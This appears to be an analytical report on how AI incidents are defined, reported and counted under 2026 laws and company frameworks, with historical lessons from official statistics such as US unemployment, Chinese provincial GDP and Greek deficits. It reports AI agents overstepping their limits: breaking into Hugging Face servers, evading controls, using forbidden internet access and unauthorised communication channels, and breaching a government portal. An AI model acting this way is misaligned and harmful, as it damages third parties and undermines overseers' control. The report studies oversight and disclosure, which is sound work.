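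New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Fischer and Presta describe the two laws' definition of an incident as essentially the same as California's. An earlier version of the New York law used a different test, tied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The three states are therefore close to a shared classification, but its threshold is so high that none of this year's known breakouts would clearly count.

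The public may see little of what developers do report. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California's law nor New York's requires public disclosure. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and no one is required to combine or publish them.

### OpenAI's three tracks

Many worrying events fall below these thresholds, so developers decide whether to disclose them. Over the summer it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with messages. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The wiki case doesn't clearly fit either category, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

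OpenAI's September 16 framework applies to misaligned behaviour, whether or not a law covers it. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needs a "minor investigation" within 12. There is no fixed period for a case that needs a "larger investigation". OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and other obligations can delay the details.

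Complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the slowest track, which has no deadline. There is good reason to go slowly, since publishing a security flaw before the victim has fixed it could invite further attacks. But cases that affect outsiders are often the ones the public most needs to know about.

OpenAI also has sole control over which cases it publishes. Employees whose request to publish a case is overruled can appeal only to senior leadership. Outsiders don't learn how many cases employees flagged or why the company rejected some of them. If employees flagged 40 cases and OpenAI published six, the page would look the same as if they had flagged only six. Publishing the number of flagged and rejected cases, with a short reason for each rejection, would make it harder to understate the total.

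The dates are also a problem. OpenAI says its first batch of reports covers behaviour it observed in the previous six months, but according to Fried and Sabin, one report concerns models that uploaded files to public hosting services in October and January.

OpenAI said that the framework leans towards disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain. The company also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that the company hopes to contribute to shared ones.

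### Four events under five sets of rules

Four cases from 2026 show how much the definitions matter. In July, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI linked the breach to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

In another case, an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

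Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

In the fourth case, Anthropic's models acted on live government websites. One of them filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The table shows how the rules apply to each case. Apart from the California officials' view of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's notification of the EU, the entries are interpretations of the definitions, not official rulings.

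| Event | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act | State laws (California now, New York and Illinois from 2027) | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Counts | Probably an incident (harm to property) | Disputed; OpenAI notified the AI Office | Below the threshold, according to California officials | Larger investigation, had the framework existed |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | Counts | Incident if it harmed property or violated rights, otherwise a hazard | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably a larger investigation |
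| Gemini's intrusions into three companies | Counts, as one event or three | Probably an incident or incidents | Disputed on the same grounds as Hugging Face | Probably not | Doesn't apply to Google |
| Anthropic's models on government sites | Counts, at least as near misses | Probably hazards | Probably not | Probably not | Doesn't apply to Anthropic |

At least four of these events are incidents under the AIID's definition. All four would probably also fit the federal definition of a control incident, but probably none qualify under the state laws. The EU total depends mainly on whether breaking into a computer system is enough to make an incident serious.

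Reporting deadlines apply only to events that cross the reporting threshold. If the Hugging Face breach had qualified in California and the reporting period had started on July 20, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, or until July 23 under a 72-hour rule. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on July 21, before both deadlines. A month's delay, as in the Medicare case, would have missed both, but no state law clearly required a report.

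### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the EU about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but they support the conclusion that the breach was reportable because they include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents.

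The opposing argument relies on the wording of the Act. As Fischer and Presta note, the breach didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. A court could still decide that taking over a company's servers is serious harm to property, although this isn't written in the Act.

Separately, the Act may not apply to the main model behind the breach, a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duty to report serious incidents may therefore not cover them. This would be a large gap, since several of this year's best-known incidents happened during tests. OpenAI might have trouble relying on this exclusion here, because agents running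 GPT-5.6 Sol, from its commercial line, also reproduced an exploit and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The broad reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, but the narrow one seems closer to its wording. OpenAI's decision to notify the authorities doesn't show which reading is correct, because companies sometimes report events that they may not have to. A clearer example of this is the German wiki case. OpenAI filed a serious incident report about it, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could find no part of the legal definition that the case obviously meets.

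Hennis suggests two reasons for filing. The code of practice states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes a cautious report less risky. OpenAI had also just said that its disclosure practices needed to expand, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Cautious filing is probably good for safety, but it makes companies' totals harder to compare, because a company that reports doubtful cases will have more "serious incidents" than an equally careless competitor that reports only clear ones.

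The California officials' view that the breach fell below their threshold is easier to explain. Three of the four categories in SB 53 require actual harm, two of them specifically death or injury. Only the fourth, which covers deception, plausibly fits. OpenAI's agents did evade controls and communicate through unauthorised channels during a test of hacking skill, not deception. But bypassing a control doesn't necessarily mean deceiving the developer, and the state would also need to find that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

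### Adding near misses and internal tests

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the failures they find.

The Hugging Face breach supports the proposal. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks later. If the May observations had counted as a reportable near miss with a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due in mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. The report might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know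 how significant the agents' communication was. But writing it would have required someone to ask what the agents were doing.

Near misses are also more useful for statistics because there are more of them. Suppose a developer has two harmful incidents and 200 near misses in a year. If harmful incidents fall to one the following year, chance could easily explain the drop. If near misses fall from 200 to 150, the drop is about 2.7 times the standard deviation expected from chance (50/√350, if the events are independent), so something has probably changed. The comparison works only if the developer searches for near misses the same way in both years, because a change in monitoring, rather than in the models, could also explain the drop.

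A wider definition has some precedent. The working definition of an incident in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes both harmful events and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Hennis finds that the EU's code of practice mentions near misses three times, although the EU's AI Act never does. Developers that sign the code should consider near misses when they identify risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update their reports on models. They should therefore already be keeping some record of near misses, but the code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents.

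The volume of alerts is a strong argument against reporting every one. Sidhu and colleagues warn that high numbers of automated alerts already create a lot of work for the people who check them. Anthropic's initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take one person about 77 working years to check at one minute each. But few of those transcripts would meet any sensible definition of a near miss, and Anthropic used Claude to review them. A regulator could require individual reports of serious near misses and a periodic count of the rest.

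Another objection is that reporting near misses could increase developers' liability, because potential plaintiffs can learn from a report that a developer knew about a weakness before it caused harm. Criminal liability is less of a worry at present, because the main US computer-crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta note that it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself. GovAI wants to pilot a legal protection, known as a safe harbour, that would reduce the legal risk of reporting. If the protection were too broad, though, a developer could escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it. A rule that barred the use of the report in court but left the developer liable for the underlying event might avoid this.

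The most serious objection is that a wider reporting duty could discourage developers from looking for incidents. A company can't report a near miss it never noticed, so it may respond by monitoring less, running fewer risky tests or telling staff to write less down. Safe harbours would help, but they wouldn't change the behaviour of a company that prefers not to know. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve would partly address this, because investigators could later search the records for events the developer had missed. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would help more.

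The case for including serious near misses and internal tests seems strong on balance. Current rules make reporting depend on whether a model happened to hurt someone, and developers run many of their most capable models internally before release. The case for a single count of all near misses is weaker, because that count would mostly measure how hard each company looked for them.

### Where the official inquiries stand

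The Commission confirmed on August 29 that it had sent its first information requests under its new enforcement powers. More than 30 AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reportedly received them. Stegmüller reported in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for details of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

By late November, more than a year after the reporting duty began, the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

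Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Uuk describes only requests for information. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, so these seem not to have begun. Several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to use the Commission's full powers, including fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what developers declare.

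The United States has no comparable federal process. Three agencies defined control incidents in their October guidance, but at the end of November Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. OpenAI has also let outsiders, including METR, investigate the Hugging Face breach. A federal agency counting control incidents nationally would still have to rely largely on what companies chose to disclose.

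## What fixed official statistics did to inflated figures

Governments dealt with contested figures long before AI companies published any. Four well-documented cases are unemployment in the United States, provincial output in China, police-recorded crime in England and Wales, and budget deficits in Greece. In each, people with a stake in the number helped produce it. Governments responded by fixing the definition, auditing the reports or moving the measurement to another body, and often did several of these at once.

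### US unemployment before and after 1940

For most of the Great Depression, the US government published no regular count of the unemployed. Because there were no official US figures, a statement to the British Parliament cited the American Federation of Labor, which reported that 34% of its affiliated unions' members were out of work (Hansard, 1933). The National Industrial Conference Board, an employers' research body, soon began publishing its own monthly estimates. The Committee on Economic Security's *Social Security In America* explains that both organisations started from the 1930 census, but their estimates diverged because they defined unemployment differently and made different assumptions about how many workers had joined the labour force since then.

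Time's *How Many?* lists the rival unemployment figures for December 1939: 8.4 million from the employers' board, 9.4 million from the AFL and 10.5 million from the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), another union federation. The CIO's figure was a quarter higher than the employers'. This is the order one would expect from their interests, though each may have believed its own number. The columnist Dorothy Thompson calculated that only about 2 million people were unemployed, partly by treating people on government relief projects as employed. Officials replied that her total would have been over 5 million if she had counted them as unemployed. They were worried because Congress was about to hold hearings on a relief budget already a third smaller than the previous year's.

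Government offices had disagreed too. *Ethelbert Stewart*, a chapter in the official history of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes a 1921 national conference on unemployment. The Bureau estimated that employment had shrunk by 5.5 million, while the US Employment Service put unemployment at 2.3 million. The conference voted to announce a figure between 3.5 and 5.5 million.

In 1930 the official in charge of tabulating an unemployment census resigned because the government was separating people who had been laid off from people with no job at all, which he thought was an attempt to shrink the count. Card's *Origins of the Unemployment Rate* reports that 5.0% of people with a usual occupation were jobless and searching for work, and another 1.6% were laid off but not yet searching. Reporting only the first group would have reduced the total by about a quarter.

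The lasting solution was a monthly survey of a sample of households, which the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the agency that ran the relief projects, began testing in December 1939. *The Current Population Survey* (Bregger, 1984) gives its official start as March 1940. The survey classified people by what they had done in a particular week. Those who had worked were counted as employed, and those who had looked for work as unemployed. Everyone else was counted as outside the labour force, except people who had not looked because they were ill, laid off or convinced that there were no jobs.

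*Special Report on Unemployment Statistics* (Bowman and Martin, 1961) describes how later rules handled people who fitted more than one category. Any work took priority over looking for work, so someone who worked for an hour on Monday and spent the rest of the week job-hunting counted as employed. Interviewers deliberately didn't ask whether people wanted a job, because the answer would depend too much on their state of mind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers activity a more objective test because actions are "overt and demonstrable". An AI incident law could similarly use a test based on whether a model entered a system without permission, which is easier to establish than whether it deceived its developer.

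The definition had little theory behind it. Bancroft (1957), in *Current Unemployment Statistics of the Census Bureau and Some Alternatives*, writes that earlier efforts had nearly collapsed in "bitter controversy" over techniques and definitions, influenced by political and economic interests. People accepted the activity test largely because interviewers with moderate training could apply it. The economist Clarence Long complained in 1942 that the result was "not unemployment at all", but the survey soon became the standard source.

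FRED's *Unemployment for United States* lists 8.36 million unemployed in March 1940, close to the employers' figure for the previous December. The comparison is rough, because the rival estimates had risen by more than 10% in January alone.

The war is an important rival explanation for the end of the dispute. The survey's count of the unemployed fell to 5.66 million by May 1941, and Card notes that the new definition gained acceptance as Washington's main worry changed from a shortage of jobs to a shortage of workers. Unions and employers had less reason to fight over unemployment as it fell and the relief projects closed. The survey probably helped by giving everyone a direct count, but nobody can say how long the competing estimates would have mattered in peacetime.

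The survey's single definition also had a large effect on the figures, because it counted people on relief projects as unemployed. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, argues that this was a mistake, since most of them had nearly full-time jobs at competitive wages. Counting them as employed would cut the standard unemployment estimates for 1934 to 1941 by between 2 and 3.5 million people, or 4 to 7 percentage points. The CIO's and the employers' estimates in December 1939 differed by only about 2.1 million, so this one classification decision could change the count by as much as the two sides disagreed.

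Darby also had a stake in the answer, because lower unemployment in the late 1930s suited the monetarist theory he was defending. But readers could check his correction and undo it if they disagreed, because the government had recorded relief workers separately. If a national count of AI incidents included totals for each type of event, people who reject the official definition could likewise apply their own.

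### One definition, different counts

Fixing the definition of unemployment did not make the counts agree. In 1950 the Census Bureau used the same definition in its monthly survey and in the national census, but the census found 20% fewer unemployed people. Bowman and Martin attribute the gap to the census's temporary interviewers, who had only a few hours' training and tended to skip questions. Bancroft reports that among people whom both sets of interviewers had asked about the same week, the census count of unemployment was 24% lower, and the interviewers disagreed on more than half of the unemployed cases.

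The gap was even larger in January 1954, when the Bureau was replacing its household sample and ran the old and new ones side by side. Time's *How Many U.S. Jobless?* gives estimates of 2,359,000 unemployed from the old sample and 3,087,000 from the new, which is 31% higher. A committee of outside statisticians concluded that the Bureau had let standards slip in the old areas while it organised the new ones, and that the higher figure was more accurate. Nobody had a clear motive to understate unemployment in the old areas. Careless measurement can therefore produce an error as large as one might expect from deliberate distortion, and an auditor who looks only for dishonesty could miss it.

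Small changes in the questions also affected the count. Until 1945, interviewers asked people who weren't looking for work why they weren't, and counted some of them as unemployed. The Bureau then dropped the question, partly because interviewers had begun to assume the answers. In June 1947 it tried asking people outside the labour force whether they wanted a job. About 2.9 million did, compared with 2.6 million officially unemployed. Four-fifths of the 2.9 million gave reasons suggesting that they weren't available for work or weren't keen to find it. But an advocate who added all 2.9 million to the unemployed could have more than doubled the official figure without falsifying any answers.

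The government handled its next change of definition more carefully. In January 1957 it began counting people on layoffs of up to 30 days and people waiting to start a new job as unemployed instead of employed. This raised the unemployment count by about 275,000, or less than 10%. Officials recalculated the figures back to 1947, so the series had no sudden jump, and continued to count the two groups separately.

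The survey was also taken away from the WPA, which had an interest in the result because a count of jobless people set an upper limit on the size of its relief programme. In 1940 the Bureau of the Budget, part of the president's office, began to review whether the survey was just "another set of numbers" or sound enough to publish. It gave the survey to the Census Bureau in 1942, when the WPA was closing down, and set up a committee of several agencies to oversee major changes. Bowman and Martin argue that deliberate exaggeration after the move would have required cooperation or negligence in two departments and several other bodies, over several administrations. They worked for the Bureau of the Budget and so were defending their own system, but the argument is a good one. The effect of the move cannot be isolated, because the Census Bureau had also redesigned the sample by October 1943.

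### Chinese provincial output

China's provinces calculated their own gross domestic product (GDP) from 1985, while the National Bureau of Statistics calculated the national figure. In 2012 the provincial figures added up to about 57.7 trillion yuan, 11% more than the national figure of 51.9 trillion. By 2018 the gap had narrowed to 1.6%, with a provincial total of 91.5 trillion yuan against an initial national figure of 90.0 trillion.

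*Increasing number of Chinese provinces failed to hit their growth targets* (2020), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, points out that local officials had a motive to inflate their figures, because their careers depended partly on meeting growth targets. Some did, including in Inner Mongolia, whose government admitted in January 2018 that it had overstated its 2016 industrial output by 40%.

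Xinhua's *China to promote unified regional calculation of GDP* (2020) gives the more innocent official explanation, attributing the gap to different accounting methods. These can produce double counting, as when a company has its head office in one province and its factory in another, and both provinces include the factory's output. The Binhai district of Tianjin cut its 2016 GDP figure by about a third after it stopped counting companies that were registered there but operated elsewhere. Officials may honestly choose to count companies by where they are registered, then keep doing so because it makes them look good.

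The National Bureau of Statistics took charge of calculating provincial GDP, starting with the 2019 figures. Local offices still took part, but Xinhua's *China reforms regional GDP accounting to boost data quality* (2019) says the Bureau would lead the work and standardise the procedures. The South China Morning Post's *China to unify regional economic data calculation from early 2020* traces the reform to 2004, though China's top leaders endorsed it only in 2017.

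The excess then disappeared. For 2019, the provinces added up to 98.5 trillion yuan, slightly less than the national figure of 99.1 trillion. But a new economic census had also raised national GDP for 2018 by 1.9 trillion yuan, or 2.1%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Bulletin on the Revision of GDP Data in 2018* (2019). The provincial excess for that year had been about 1.4 trillion, so the national revision would have closed the gap even if every province had kept its old figure.

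The provincial figures are better evidence that the takeover mattered. Xinhua's *China to issue revised local GDP numbers under unified accounting* (2019) announced that the new system would also apply to past years. The revisions that followed cut Tianjin's reported GDP for 2018 by 29% and Shandong's by 13%, while raising the figures for some other provinces. These changes largely offset each other, so most of the correction was not visible in the national total. Similarly, an industry-wide total of AI incidents could stay steady even if an audit found that some developers had been reporting far too few and others had been counting the same event twice.

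Growth rates were harder to correct. BOFIT calculates that provincial growth for 2019, weighted by the size of each province's economy, was 6.5%, while the national figure was 6.1%. Nineteen of the 31 provinces and regions reported growth in line with their targets or, in one case, slightly above. Growth was the figure that mattered for officials' careers, and it still looked inflated in the first year of the new system. But seven provinces reported missing their targets by at least a percentage point and five by less, which is more shortfalls than one would expect if every province were making up its numbers.

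The reform changed both the method and the measuring body in the same year as a census, so their effects are hard to separate. It also couldn't show that Chinese GDP figures are accurate. When provinces calculated their own output, a mismatch with the national total was at least a warning sign. Now the same bureau produces both, so they would match even if both were wrong. The South China Morning Post reports suggestions that Beijing might adjust the data to meet a Communist Party goal for the size of the economy in 2020, and a matching provincial total would not rule that out.

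### Police-recorded crime in England and Wales

The police count of crime in England and Wales depends on whether officers record what the public reports. Until 2002, some forces generally accepted a victim's account, while others wanted supporting evidence before they recorded a crime. The National Crime Recording Standard, adopted in April 2002, required all forces to record an incident if it was probably a crime and there was no credible evidence to the contrary.

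Recorded crime rose by 7% in the first year. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, estimated that the new standard had raised the count by 10%. Without the change, recorded crime would therefore have fallen by about 3% (1.07/1.10 is 0.97). The government's large household survey, which asks people about crimes they have experienced whether or not they told the police, showed no rise in crime that year. Anyone who read only the police figures could have mistaken better recording for more crime. A new federal count of AI control incidents could mislead people in the same way if recording became stricter while models became safer.

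The standard stayed in force, but the checks on it weakened. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, reviewed the quality of forces' crime data until 2007. In the years that followed, police-recorded crime fell faster than crime in the household survey. In January 2013 the Office for National Statistics suggested that forces were following the standard less closely. Later that year James Patrick, a serving London police officer, told a parliamentary committee that colleagues were misrecording crimes. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, stripped police-recorded crime of its "National Statistics" designation, a mark of quality.

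In November 2014, the police inspectorate estimated from a national inspection that forces failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The rate was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Workload, poor supervision and weak knowledge of the rules explained much of the problem, though some officers also described pressure to keep the figures down. Home secretaries had set forces targets for reducing crime for much of the previous decade, and leaving a crime unrecorded helped to meet them.

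The inspectorate then began checking forces one by one. By its 2021–22 round, it estimated that they recorded 92.4% of reported crimes, up from 80.5% in 2014. That improvement would raise the police count by about 15% even if the public reported the same crimes. Recorded violence more than doubled in the five years after the 2014 inspection, partly because of new offences and wider categories. The household survey showed no comparable increase.

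Of the four cases, this one most clearly separates the effect of the definition from the effect of the audit. The basic rule was the same in 2003, 2013 and 2022. Compliance appears to have weakened after the external checks ended and improved after inspectors returned, which suggests that the rule needed regular checking to keep working. No other body took over the recording, so that can't explain the improvement. But other things changed besides the inspections. The government had dropped its national crime targets in 2010, and the 2014 scandal gave chief constables a strong reason to record crime properly.

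### Greek deficits

All European Union members calculate their budget deficits under common accounting rules. Greece showed that such rules can achieve little if a government controls the underlying records. In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government raised the reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP and the expected deficit for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the 2009 deficit at 13.6% in April 2010 and 15.4% that November.

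The jump from 3.7% to 15.4% overstates the misreporting. The original 3.7% was a forecast, made before the recession reduced tax revenue and an election year pushed up spending, so some of the difference was a real deterioration. The revision for 2008 is better evidence of misreporting, because Greece first reported that year's figure after the year had ended. The European Commission concluded in January 2010 that Greece's figures had suffered from poor methods and deliberate misreporting.

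The accounting rules barely changed between the low figures and the high ones. Part of the last revision came from applying the rules more strictly, which moved loss-making public companies into the government's accounts. The Greek authorities had always had a shared classification, but they had been able to choose how faithfully to follow it.

Eurostat had been suspicious for years because Greece had also revised its deficits sharply upwards in 2004. But it could only question the figures that governments sent. The Commission asked for stronger powers in 2005, and member states refused. In July 2010 they allowed Eurostat to inspect the accounts of public bodies when it suspected a serious problem. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for governments that misreport their deficit or debt deliberately or through serious negligence.

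The EU has used these powers on countries other than Greece. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years. It fined Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over misreported debt in the state of Salzburg. In both cases a regional government had produced the false figures, so an audit limited to national accounts would probably have missed them. An AI regulator would face a similar choice between checking only a developer's published total and examining the records of the teams and contractors that produced it.

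The fines show that investigators could find misreporting, but they don't show how much investigators missed. The fines also can't show whether governments became more honest overall, because a government can add to its debt in ways that never appear in the deficit.

In 2010 Greece made its statistical office formally independent of the finance ministry. Eurostat accepted the new office's figures, but Greek prosecutors pursued the office's head, Andreas Georgiou, over accusations that he had inflated the 2009 deficit. In 2017 an appeal court convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote of the office's board. A statistician who expects this treatment has a reason to produce the number that domestic politicians want, even in a legally independent office.

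### When the official figure is the distorted one

In these four cases, a central authority generally made the figures more reliable, but in Argentina it made them less reliable. In early 2007 the government replaced senior staff at the national statistics institute who worked on the consumer price index. The institute then reported inflation of about 8% a year until 2011. Alberto Cavallo, an economist who collected online supermarket prices every day, found inflation of about 20% a year over the same period.

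After four years, prices would have risen by 36% at the official rate and by 107% at Cavallo's. Payments on some government bonds rose with the official index, so a low figure saved the government money as well as embarrassment. Argentina still had a single index run by one national body, which made the distortion worse because contracts and statistics throughout the economy relied on the false number.

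Rival estimates appeared in Argentina, as they had in the United States in the 1930s, but this time they were closer to the truth. The government fined private economists who published them, so opposition members of Congress, who were protected from prosecution, began releasing an average of the private figures. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 for the quality of its data and lifted the censure only in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index.

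An outside estimate isn't necessarily more accurate than an official one. *Isador Lubin*, another chapter in the history of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recounts a dispute over the cost of living during the Second World War. The government was limiting wage rises, and union representatives claimed that living costs had risen by at least 43.5% since January 1941. The Bureau's index showed a rise of 23.5%. Both sides could make their case in public, but neither controlled the committee of three independent economists that reviewed the Bureau's methods. The committee estimated that the index was too low by only 3 or 4 percentage points. The unions were right that the index missed some of the decline in the quality of goods, but they had greatly exaggerated the effect.

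Political pressure on that Bureau also long predates the present administration. In January 1930 President Hoover announced that employment had started to rise, based on the first returns from an experimental weekly index. Frances Perkins, then New York's industrial commissioner, replied that the period was too short to show this, and the Bureau's regular monthly figures soon supported her view. According to the official history, the politically explosive differences between government estimates hastened the retirement of the Bureau's commissioner, Ethelbert Stewart.

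On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed a later commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. That morning, the Bureau had reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it had cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump justified the dismissal by saying the figures were "rigged" to make Republicans and himself look bad. White House officials also cited the size of the revisions as a sign that the Bureau was unreliable.

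The administration offered no evidence of rigging, and the revisions have an ordinary explanation. The Bureau publishes its first estimate before many employers have replied, then updates it as more respond. Falling response rates are a fair reason to worry about accuracy, but career staff compile the estimates, and the commissioner doesn't set the figures.

The dismissal could weaken trust in the figures even if nobody alters them. If the next commissioner reports strong job growth, some readers will wonder whether a weak report would have got the commissioner fired, and they will trust the good news less than they would have before August 2025. An office that counts AI incidents would have the same problem if ministers who wanted to promote their country's AI industry could dismiss the head of the office after a quarter with many incidents. It would help to give the head a fixed term, set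 publication dates in advance and let outsiders examine the underlying records.

### What the histories lack

None of these histories has a comparison group of similar places that didn't adopt the reform at the time, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the reform. The US survey began shortly before the war ended mass unemployment, and China's takeover coincided with an economic census. The English household survey is a partial substitute because it gives a separate measure of crime, but it can't show how well the police would have recorded crime without inspections.

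Another problem is that governments tend to reform a statistic after a scandal, when the figures are unusually bad and officials are already embarrassed, so some improvement would probably follow even if the reform did nothing. The choice of cases is also biased towards misreporting that somebody discovered. If a government's cheating was never discovered, these histories would either omit that government or treat its statistics as reliable.

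England and Wales could have provided a better test, because the inspectorate visited their 43 local police forces at different times. Suppose it had randomly chosen half of them to inspect first. If accuracy rose from 80% to 92% in those forces and from 80% to 88% in the ones still waiting, we could attribute only 4 of the 12 points of improvement to the visits. Even that estimate might be too low, because forces that know an inspection is coming may improve before it happens. Researchers have run such trials on audits in other fields, and an AI regulator with too few auditors to check every developer at once could also randomize the order to measure the effect of its audits.

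## Whether misreporting moves to categories nobody checks

Inspections led English police forces to record more of the crimes that people reported, but the inspections couldn't show whether forces had begun to distort something else. Measuring this displacement requires data on both the figure that a rule covers and the categories where an organization could hide the difference. Data on European public debt cover both, because an accounting identity links the deficit, which governments are under pressure to keep low, to the borrowing that the deficit leaves out.

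### Borrowing outside the deficit

If a government borrows to cover its deficit, its debt should rise by the same amount. When debt rises by more or less than that, economists call the difference a stock-flow adjustment:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

Suppose a government reports a deficit of 2.9% of GDP, just under the European Union's 3% limit, but its debt rises by 4.4% of GDP. The adjustment is the difference, 1.5% of GDP. If the government spent that money on shares that keep their value, it has an asset to show for the extra debt, and the reported deficit is accurate. If it covered the losses of a state railway and recorded the payment as a purchase of shares, the true deficit was 4.4%.

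Von Hagen and Wolff calculated these adjustments for 15 EU countries from 1980 to 2003 and found that they averaged 1.56% of GDP a year. By 2003, Greece's debt was 43 percentage points of GDP higher than its recorded deficits since 1988 could explain. Its deficit figures later proved badly wrong.

A large adjustment doesn't prove that a government is hiding anything, so von Hagen and Wolff looked at what changed when governments had more reason to hide things. They treat the Stability and Growth Pact, which pressed governments to stay under the 3% limit, as binding from 1998. The correlation between adjustments and reported deficits was −0.03 before then and −0.53 from 1998 to 2003, meaning that larger adjustments tended to go with smaller reported deficits in the later period.

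Their main regression uses 263 observations to estimate how much an extra point of adjustment adds to debt. The answer should be one point if adjustments and deficits are unrelated, and zero if each extra point of adjustment replaces a point of reported deficit. Before 1998 an extra point added 0.91 points to debt. Afterwards it added 0.25 less, with a standard error of 0.08, so about a quarter of each extra point seems to have replaced reported deficit. The estimated drop ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 when they left out particular countries or years.

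The effect was concentrated among governments that the limit constrained, which von Hagen and Wolff identified as those expected to add more than 3% of GDP to their debt in a year. With surplus years excluded, the drop was 0.62 larger for these governments than for the others, whose drop was indistinguishable from zero. With a standard error of 0.29, the true difference could be close to zero or close to one. Still, the two-category model predicts that when the target is fixed, a government trying to get under the limit should behave differently from one already well below it.

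Von Hagen and Wolff report that, after 1998, each extra point of deficit due to the business cycle went with adjustments that were 0.83 to 0.88 points lower, compared with about 0.2 points lower for the rest of the deficit. They conclude that governments used adjustments to hide deficits in downturns, as Milesi-Ferretti's model predicts. But economists estimate the cyclical part of the deficit from how far output is above or below its trend, so it doesn't depend on how a government records its spending. Taken literally, the coefficient means that adjustments were lower in downturns, perhaps because governments bought more assets in good years. The result for governments near the 3% limit is better evidence of hiding deficits.

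Later data on 27 EU countries, from 1991 to 2012, also link fiscal rules to larger adjustments. In countries that used the euro or were within two or three years of joining, adjustments were larger than in other countries by about 2% of government spending, or roughly 1% of GDP. From 1998 onwards, stricter national budget rules were associated with larger adjustments, while stricter debt rules were associated with smaller ones. Debt rules may make it harder to hide borrowing, or they may encourage governments to sell assets to make their debt look smaller. Among the 15 older members alone, the link with euro membership was too weak to distinguish from chance once the analysis included national rules.

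Buti and colleagues tried to separate adjustments that hide deficits from asset sales that reduce debt. They found that the deficit-hiding adjustments rise with the reported deficit, whereas von Hagen and Wolff found that total adjustments fall as the reported deficit rises. Both papers treat their result as a sign of creative accounting. Either could be right, since a government in trouble has more to hide and successful hiding makes its reported deficit smaller. But if a correlation in either direction can count as evidence of hiding, neither result is very strong evidence alone.

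### Innocent adjustments and faulty ones

Many adjustments have ordinary causes. Suppose a government sells a bond for €90 that will repay €110 after four years and pays no interest in between. Official debt rises by €110 at the sale, but the bond covers only €90 of deficit, so the adjustment is €20. The €20 of interest then adds €5 a year to the deficit while the debt stays the same, so the adjustment is −€5 in each of the four years. The adjustments add up to zero, but someone who looked only at the first might suspect misreporting.

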